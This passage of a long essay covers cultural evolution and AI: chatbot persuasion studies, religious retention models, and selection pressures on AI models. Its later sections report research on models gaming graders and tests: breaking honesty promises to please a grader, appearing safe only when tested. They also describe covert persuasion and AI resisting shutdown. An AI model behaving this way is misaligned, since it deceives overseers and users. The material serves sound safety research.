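If the Amish replaced the modern West, selection would be doing what Hanson says it has stopped doing. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why, in that case, he calls the outcome a problem for humanity. The losses he warns about, such as liberal norms and innovation, are losses by the standards of the culture that is disappearing. Hanson replied in the comments that this is the point, since people value things about their culture that its successors would discard. He compared them to Romans who loved Roman culture and so had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. He asks people to look at their culture from outside only so that they will notice the threat.

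That reply makes the argument clearer but narrower, because it gives only people who like the modern world, and not the Amish, a reason to worry about its survival. It also means that making a culture more adaptive is worthwhile only if enough of what people value survives the change. One of Hanson's own suggestions shows how much could be lost. He told Ivan that for-profit orphanages would produce plenty of children if the law allowed them to sell the children at 18. He does not favour this solution, and he acknowledges that it would be slavery under current law, but he thinks it belongs on the list of options. A society that adopted it might well solve its fertility problem, but it would take away a freedom that most people would consider more important than growth.

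## How does AI change what people inherit, keep and abandon?

In Hanson's account and the earlier models of inheritance, people learn their values from other people. They now learn partly from machines too. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argued in *Machine culture* (2023) that intelligent machines change all three things that make a culture evolve: how much variety it contains, how people pass ideas on, and which ideas spread.

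Their clearest example of new variety is the board game Go. Professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, judging by a program that plays better than any human. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that almost no human would have made. Human play then suddenly improved. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also started making moves that neither people nor AlphaGo had made before. They could soon tell that the new moves worked because Go has a winner, but a new moral idea has no such test.

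### Teachers, peers and filters

A chatbot that explains a passage of scripture or helps with homework acts as a teacher, so it is a source of oblique transmission. One that people ask about a quarrel with a friend is closer to a peer. Recommendation systems are filters because they affect which people and ideas someone comes across. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that companies often tune these systems to hold users' attention, which can favour emotional and morally charged material.

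AI models are also subject to selection. Developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, and users choose between rival models. Raters can reward an answer only for seeming right, so Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this process might spread highly believable myths.

A few companies train nearly all the chatbots people use, whereas human teachers number in the millions and disagree with one another. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that five companies together have more than 95% of the market and over 1.5 billion weekly users. Many of these users are at an age when people often leave their childhood religion. Nearly half of the conversations in a large study of ChatGPT use came from people aged 18 to 25, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*.

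ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week, according to an OpenAI analysis reported in Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026). About 22 million concern the study and interpretation of religious texts, 16 million concern customs and holidays, and roughly as many concern belief, meaning and spiritual guidance. Requests about Islam rose during Ramadan and requests about Christianity rose around Easter, which suggests that many users practise the religion they ask about.

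OpenAI says AI should strengthen religious communities without replacing them, and should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". That is hard to do when someone asks what a verse means, because most answers favour some readings over others. Some believers may want an arbiter anyway. In *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (2026), the psychologist David DeSteno describes studies in which people who were more religious were more likely to see chatbots as moral authorities and asked them for moral guidance more often. In a survey by the research firm Barna, 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually (Christianity Daily, *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI*, 2026). Only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to guide their members on using AI (Christianity Daily, *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*, 2026).

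### Do chatbots treat religions evenly?

Israelsen and colleagues tested 20 models on every possible move between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. In each case, a simulated user had belonged to one group all their life, felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. A separate AI judge scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Its scores on a sample of the answers were close to those of six human raters.

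None of the 20 models treated every group even-handedly, which would mean encouraging people to join a group about as much as to leave it. On average, they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and were least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism. So these models do not simply push people towards unbelief, although earlier research that Israelsen and colleagues cite found that models over-represent Western secular views when answering factual questions about religion and morals.

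Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while the other companies' models tended to encourage whatever the user was considering. Differences between models, including in how they treated particular religions, explained about 36% of the variation in scores. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that much of this comes from the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds. If so, a company could change the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive about leaving their religion, perhaps without intending to.

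Some groups are harder to leave than others, so uneven treatment isn't necessarily bias. One model warned a Jewish user who was considering becoming a Jehovah's Witness that former members report high psychological costs of leaving, and a worried friend might say the same. But if models respond this way to strict groups in general, they will discourage people from joining the groups that depend most on commitment. The study did not test the Amish or treat the Haredim separately from other Jews. It also measured only the models' answers, and nobody knows how many users act on them.

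### How far can a chatbot move someone?

The largest persuasion experiments are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments covering 707 issues, in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points.

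Giving the models personal information about the user increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting what it knows about them, but the researchers gave the models only a few facts about each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A church or a sect could probably afford to make a small AI model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and trained a second model to predict which of its replies would change people's minds. Using those predictions to choose replies raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o.

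*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

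The people in these conversations mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and they were talking to strangers. A parent or a rabbi has known the listener for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. AI did affect behaviour in the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, where it raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person, out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision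 about donating. Leaving a religion is a much bigger step than signing a petition or giving away a few pence, so we can't tell from these experiments how many people a chatbot would persuade to leave.

### When nobody has assigned the topic

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a particular subject with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a chatbot for everyday tasks and let them choose their own subjects. After four weeks, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

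After five weeks, only a third of those participants had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the eight weeks. The secret campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation about basic income, which another group had at the end. In a hypothetical vote, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

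Low exposure explains only part of this difference, and a few passing remarks evidently have a much weaker effect than a direct argument. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

This result implies that whoever can decide what people talk about has an advantage in passing on values. Parents and schools can make a child discuss religion with an AI tutor every morning, but a company that wants to influence its users secretly has to wait for an opening, such as one of the 70 million requests about religion that ChatGPT receives each week.

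### Do the changes last?

A single conversation has a small effect in the long run. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Repetition could matter more than the strength of any one conversation. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by ten points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the effects of monthly conversations add up. Their opinion would eventually stay about 7 to 17 points from where it started, and would drift back if the conversations stopped. Nobody has tested whether effects add up this way. Velez and colleagues found no clear increase from week to week, but most of their participants saw few arguments.

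There is much less evidence on moral values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral they found various actions, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed half of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, and the other half with a neutral one. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

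The design makes these changes hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even without persuasion. The average rating in the neutral condition was already near the middle, so it would not show this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out, but a larger study with the direction of argument assigned at random would be more convincing. Two weeks is also a short time for a moral belief, and the effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer was mostly weak or temporary.

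### When AI makes people more alike

AI might also narrow the range of values in a society without making any one value more persuasive. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that language models represent some communities poorly because the training data contains little of their writing. If people in these communities use AI to edit their text, the corrections could gradually remove what is distinctive about it. Teng and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after the researchers warned them about the bias.

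In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) model how this loss of variety could slow a culture's progress. They distinguish between people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, and people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

In each round of the model, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few do better than the original, and they become the models for the next round. If the best person's skill is z, each learner's new skill is a random draw from a distribution that peaks at z − α and has a spread of β. The distribution is a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail. When N people all copy the same person, the average learner reaches

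z − α + 0.58β,

and the best learner reaches, on average,

z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

AI reduces both the typical error, α, and the spread, β. The table uses the reductions from Zhong and colleagues' main example, for 1,000 people with made-up starting values of α = 5 and β = 1.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner compared with z | Best learner compared with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
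| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, people who use AI as a substitute have the highest average skill in any one round, so others copy their habit. But if everyone uses AI this way, the best performance improves less than half as fast as it does in a population that uses AI as a complement, which takes the lead after 18 rounds.

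Separating people into groups can prevent the worse habit, using AI as a substitute rather than a complement, from taking over. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups, who copied one another's use of AI mostly within their own group. The group that used AI as a complement eventually became more skilled, and its habit spread to the others. When everyone mixed freely, substitution spread everywhere before the long-term advantage of complementary use could appear. The groups had to stay largely separate for this to work. In one successful run, people met someone from their own group at least 85% of the time, and in a wider set of simulations that share had to be more than 90%.

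The model covers skill, which everyone in it can see and rank. People don't agree on how to rank values, so the argument applies only to values with visible benefits. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support and assumes that everyone uses the same AI system. Still, it gives a concrete version of Hanson's worry that a world where everyone copies everyone else loses norms whose benefits take a long time to appear.

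### Hearing one's own opinions back

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a different way AI could reduce variety. Developers train models on what people think, and people then treat the models' answers as independent evidence, even though those answers partly repeat people's own opinions.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. Everyone makes observations of their own. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each time a piece of old evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

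(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is above 1, the echo of early opinions grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. For 100 people, the number is 1.21 with weights of 0.11 in both directions and 0.81 with weights of 0.09.

Having a billion users doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because the weight the AI gives each person's beliefs, λ₁, probably falls as the number of people grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the expression equals λ₂, people's trust in the AI relative to themselves. People would then have to trust the AI more than themselves for the feedback between their beliefs and the AI's to grow. Some believers who treat a chatbot as a moral authority may already trust it that much.

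Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The same AI model played all 100 people and the authority, so the result may reflect that model more than human society.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Over time, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. Their main measure turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures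 suggested a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. Users may also have started writing about fewer things because they had learned what the chatbot was good for, without their values changing.

### Communities that shut the world out

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could instead help some communities keep their beliefs for centuries. He isn't confident that this will happen, and he sets aside several other dangers by assuming that:

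- AI systems broadly do what people want and do not seize power;
- power stays spread among people roughly as it is now;
- governments share the wealth from AI, so people can live without working and most can afford AI assistants;
- governments neither force AI systems to show people opposing views nor allow complete freedom to build closed communities, so something like today's norms continues.

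Even then, he expects the outside world to become more frightening. AI could test provocative ideas and produce entertainment much faster than people can, which might make both much better at capturing attention. Skilled manipulation is now worth the effort mainly against the very rich, but cheap AI labour could make everyone a target. Parents would have good reason to protect their children from all this.

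Isolation would also become easier. Religious parents who want to avoid mainstream culture currently have to check books and websites, find another curriculum, and often accept worse versions of what other children have. AI could write thousands of novels that share the parents' values and are as exciting as secular bestsellers. It could teach advanced calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Small communities have found it hard to keep their members' full attention because talented writers and teachers are scarce, and AI would remove that scarcity.

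Isolation also puts people at an economic disadvantage today, because those from closed communities often lack the qualifications and contacts for good jobs. That disadvantage would mostly disappear if nobody had to work. Shlegeris adds that if medicine stops people from ageing, the elders who set a community's rules could still be in charge a thousand years later. He also thinks voting rights might stay with people who were alive when advanced AI arrived, since otherwise whoever had the most descendants would gain all the power. Closed communities could then remain an important group of voters.

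Many people Shlegeris knows are more optimistic than he is. They expect that people who thought carefully, with AI to help them examine the evidence, would give up beliefs that don't survive scrutiny. Shlegeris replies that most people care more about the beliefs central to their identity than about believing whatever they would believe if they were wiser and better informed. He thinks that if an AI system told devout Christians their faith was unfounded, they would switch to another AI system. He suspects that his friends expect otherwise because they value truth-seeking unusually highly.

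This reply is plausible for committed adults, especially if competing companies sell AI to suit every belief. It is weaker for their children, who have not yet decided which beliefs are central to their identity. Shlegeris expects the children's libraries to be filtered and their messages monitored, so his forecast depends on parents being able to control which AI their children use.

### Could AI draw people out instead?

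That control may be hard to keep. A teenager with doubts once had to find a sympathetic outsider or a forbidden book, and risk getting caught. Now the teenager can ask a chatbot on a borrowed phone at any hour. And if religious people are particularly willing to treat chatbots as moral authorities, some may listen to a chatbot over their own clergy.

An income without work would make it easier to leave a closed community as well as to stay in one. Someone who grows up in such a community without gaining useful qualifications now risks poverty if they leave, but under Shlegeris's assumptions they could still live comfortably. It isn't obvious which effect on retention would be larger.

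AI tutors may also be poor at passing on faith. Parents' regular worship may persuade children because it shows that the parents are sincere. If so, a tutor can't replace it, because the tutor gives up nothing by explaining a creed. Children might learn more about their religion from a tutor but have less reason to believe it.

The internet is the nearest precedent for whether AI will draw people out of closed religious communities or help seal those communities off, and it doesn't give much support to either view. Haredi internet use has grown with no clear rise in departures, but it hasn't sealed the community off either. AI might have a larger effect in either direction, because it can answer a particular person's doubts, which a website can't, and write novels for the community, which a filter can't.

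### Higher or lower retention?

In the two-group model, Shlegeris's forecast means a higher retention rate and the opposing forecast means a lower one. The earlier example from Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model shows roughly how large the change might be. In that example, parents succeed with 60% of their children, and the other children copy someone outside the home. If 62.5% of the people these children might copy belong to the community, the community retains 85% of its children overall.

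Suppose that AI takes over half of this influence outside the home. Retention rises to 92.5% if the AI always teaches the community's values and falls to 72.5% if it never does. The table shows the two-group model's results for a community that starts at 0.1% of the population, with the same birth rates as before. The first row represents an almost completely sealed community. In the last row, outside AI also halves the parents' own success, to 30%.

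| Effect of AI | Retention | Long-run share | Generation when it becomes a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community keeps almost everyone | 98% | 97% | 7th |
| AI teaches the community's values | 92.5% | 89% | 7th |
| No effect | 85% | 78% | 8th |
| AI teaches other values | 72.5% | 60% | 10th |
| AI also halves parents' success | 52% | 29% | never |

Better isolation would bring a Haredi majority only about one generation sooner, because the community already keeps 85% of its children and retention has little room to rise. Weaker retention could prevent a majority. The effects on a single generation are smaller. At present fertility, the next generation of Haredim would be about 2.9 times the size of this one with 92.5% retention, and 2.2 times with 72.5%.

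Scattered minorities, such as a small religious group spread across many cities, could gain more from AI than groups like the Amish, who already live among their own. For a minority that is 5% of the population, AI that always taught the minority's values would raise retention from 62% to 81%. AI that never taught them would lower it by only one percentage point, because the people around the minority already teach other values.

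These calculations leave out parents' reactions. If parents adjust their teaching to their surroundings, as in Bisin and Verdier's model, they would offset some of the harm from outside AI and some of the benefit from a friendly tutor.

The most direct evidence would be how many people raised with AI have left their community by the age of 30, but a child who is ten now will not turn 30 until 2046. Researchers could look at departures by the age of 20 instead. Comparing families that use AI with families that refuse it could mislead, because those that refuse are probably stricter in other ways too. If a network of religious schools could not introduce AI tutors everywhere at once, it could choose at random which schools got them first. Researchers could then check whether pupils still practised the religion several years later, which would be better evidence than their opinions after a lesson.

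AI companies might be able to learn sooner from their records how many religious questions come from people thinking of leaving their religion, and whether devout users switch to another system after a chatbot contradicts their beliefs, as Shlegeris predicts. The answer could also differ between communities. If children leave religious communities that allow general-purpose chatbots but stay in those that allow only their own AI, the latter will make up a growing share of religious people, even if religion as a whole is shrinking.

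## What is selected for when minds can be copied and designed?

Values that spread through births spread slowly because children take years to grow up, which is why the forecasts for the Amish and the Haredim run over centuries. If an AI system holds values, anyone with enough computers can spread them much faster, by starting a thousand copies of the system in an afternoon.

### How copying changes selection

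Producing a human adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing, and the adult has only half of each parent's genes. An AI system could make perfect copies of itself without limit, as Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Children also don't always keep their parents' values. About 85% of Amish children stay Amish, for example, whereas a new copy of an AI model starts with everything the original had, including its values. The copy may diverge later if it keeps learning from its own experience.

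The number of running copies of an AI model depends on how much people will pay for its work and how many computers can run it, not on anyone's wish for a family. It falls to zero when every operator switches the model off.

Near-perfect copying also removes the errors that kept restoring variety in Boyd and Richerson's model. Once the fastest-growing variant has replaced the others, selection can't change the population further unless someone designs new variants. The values that can win therefore depend heavily on which variants designers try.

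The usual description of such a contest is the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be variant i's share of all copies, fᵢ the rate at which its numbers grow, and f̄ the average growth rate across all copies. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A variant gains share whenever it grows faster than the average. With only two variants, the equation becomes

dx/dt = (f₁ − f₂)x(1 − x),

which has the same form as Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's equation for two groups of parents who differ in how well they teach.

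Suppose a variant makes up 1% of all copies and grows by 20% a month, while the rest grow by 10%. The ratio of the faster variant to the others starts at 1 to 99 and is 1.2/1.1 times as large after each month. The variant passes half after

ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53 months.

| Months | Share of the faster variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 36 | 19% |
| 48 | 40% |
| 60 | 65% |
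| 72 | 84% |

In the two-group model, a high-fertility sect that started at 1% took about 150 years to become a majority. A shortage of computers would not change how quickly the faster-growing AI variant gains share if it reduced both variants' growth factors by the same proportion. The slower variant might then shrink instead of growing, but the shares would be the same.

Real changes could be much more abrupt. A developer can replace every copy of an old model with a new one in a day, so a set of values could go from 1% of copies to half without outcompeting other values.

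### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. If he is right on both points, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

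He argues that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will vary, because companies and armies will adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers modify what they already have and reuse data and designs even when they train a model from scratch. Finally, people will adopt some agents more than others. Useful agents will spread, but so will agents that only seem useful or that a business relies on too much to switch off.

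Hendrycks gives the example of one company that tells its AI agents never to break the law and another that tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will generally do better, and competitors will copy them or lose to them. He therefore thinks it is not enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete it. As AI systems take over more decisions, including how to build the next AI systems, he expects people to have less and less control over the outcome.

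How fast this would happen depends on the size of the advantage. If law-abiding agents grow by 10% a month and lawbreaking agents by 11%, the lawbreakers need about 42 years to go from 1% of the population to half. If people detect and withdraw 2% of the lawbreaking copies each month, the lawbreakers grow by only 8.8% and lose share. Selection favours selfish behaviour only if its rewards outweigh the risk of detection.

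Hendrycks's historical evidence is mostly about how easily people could detect selfishness in AI systems. In 1997, the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves because they perform better, even though nobody fully understands them. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, which would make selfishness harder to notice, but it does not show that the systems become selfish.

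### Blind selection and breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution happens either way, but argue that only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners, tends to produce selfishness, and that the results of breeding depend on what the breeder wants.

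Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates, but AI models are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. Natural selection also describes AI development less well because companies borrow improvements from one another. For example, a company could copy a rival agent's planning method without copying its willingness to break the law.

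Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army, for example, could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. AI could also "go feral" if it began copying itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if the copies varied and competed for money and computing power. They add that intelligent AI systems might instead plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind, but AI systems would direct it instead of humans.

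Competition might still produce selfish AI that no company wanted, though Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine* that ruthless companies need not make ruthless products, because customers decide what sells. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, as has nuclear power. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security. Boudry also argues that even rival states want weapons that obey them.

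These comparisons are only partly reassuring. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a customer may never learn that an AI agent lied on their behalf, and may even profit from the lie. Boudry credits nuclear safety largely to public fear and says strict regulation followed, so nuclear power is better evidence that outside pressure improves safety than that competition does. Hendrycks's counterexample is TikTok, whose rivals copied its addictive short clips because people watched them.

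An AI system might also understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Natural selection would produce selfish AI only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers didn't notice and select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. Their reply rebuts Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it leaves open whether training could produce selfish or deceptive AI in some other way.

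### Who does the selecting?

Developers select AI models by training and releasing them, users by choosing between them, and rival companies by copying whatever sells. These selectors can want different things. Boudry notes that some models became so careful that customers complained they were boring, which gives a developer a reason to make the next version less careful.

Users can also keep a model in use after its developer decides to retire it. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. A model that people grow attached to has an advantage that has little to do with the quality of its advice. Hendrycks expects some AI systems to make themselves hard to switch off by appealing to people's compassion, and thinks this could lead governments to grant them rights. If those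 rights included votes, copying AI systems could become a way to win elections.

A persona can spread separately from the model that produces it. If a user publishes the instructions that bring out a persona, other people can reproduce it in their own chats, perhaps even on a different company's model. Personas that encourage users to share them would then tend to become more common. This is closer to blind selection than anything a developer does, because it can happen without anyone intending the overall result.

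Developers automate most of their selection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers are breeders in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but they mostly just set the criteria. The grader that applies them is often a program or another model, and nobody reads most of what it scores.

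### Side effects of breeding

The replicator equation also describes some kinds of training. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) cites a 1997 result by Börgers and Sarin that certain forms of reinforcement learning converge to it under suitable conditions. In this case, different ways of behaving compete inside a single model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this idea to predict how training will change a language model. The developers predicted a behaviour's later frequency more accurately by combining how common it was before reinforcement learning with how much better it scored than the alternatives. In each batch of training, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts, with an average advantage of Ā, gains weight in proportion to πĀ. For the same advantage, a behaviour seen in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one seen in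 1%. A behaviour the model never tries cannot spread, however well it would score.

Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and ω the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, changes by

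ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs).

The covariance is the effect of selection. It is positive when answers that show the trait become more likely, for whatever reason. The second term is the effect of changes in the same answer's trait score, and it is zero when the trait depends only on the question and the answer.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step of training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between flattery and this change in likelihood is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24% of answers. The calculation is the same whether the grader rewarded flattery itself or something that often came with it.

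Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the grader rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence on the model by the end of training. When they were right half the time, one run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 75% and at 90%, two runs in three did. Models trained without suggestions got 99% of the questions right, so the arithmetic was not too hard.

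This probably happens because a suggestion that is right half the time beats random guessing among four options, which succeeds 25% of the time. While the model still can't do the sums, following suggestions earns reward and can become a habit. The percentages are rough because each setting had three runs. The Price equation also accounts for changes after they happen and does not forecast them.

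Soubki and colleagues compare this to the work of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. The comparison makes domestication less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich find it, because a breeder can control which animals reproduce without controlling everything their descendants inherit.

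### Learning to please the grader

Training might also teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers intended. Such reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that shares its developers' aims.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3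 model from a single training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, models also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. The results do not show how a model behaves after safety training, and not every model seems to develop this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project that tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, did not find the effect.

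One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

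Training on more kinds of task may favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose 10,000 training steps are divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 steps, while a habit of working out what the grader will score highly can earn it in all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, the trick is useful in only ten steps, but the general habit is still useful in all of them. Developers want varied training because it makes models more capable, so they may strengthen reward-seeking without meaning to.

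This partly answers Boudry and Friederich's doubt about a gradual build-up. Reward-seeking grew step by step within a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues argue that a competent reward-seeker gives the grader nothing to penalise. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a related problem in four test environments, where models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. Sometimes the models' ordinary scores stayed level or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer who looked only at those scores couldn't select against it.

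Seeking reward falls short of selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, because a model that wants a high score on its current task may not care whether anyone copies it or switches it off. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seekers in a wider class of AI systems that pursue things associated with their own selection. A model that sought to be deployed as widely as possible would be much closer to what Hendrycks fears.

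Developers can also select for good traits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations in areas such as health and education to train truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. They studied whether these traits carry over to situations outside the training. This approach resembles breeding dogs for docility, and it has the same difficulty as any other training, since the grader has to distinguish a truthful model from one that has learned to appear truthful.

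### Traits that pass from model to model

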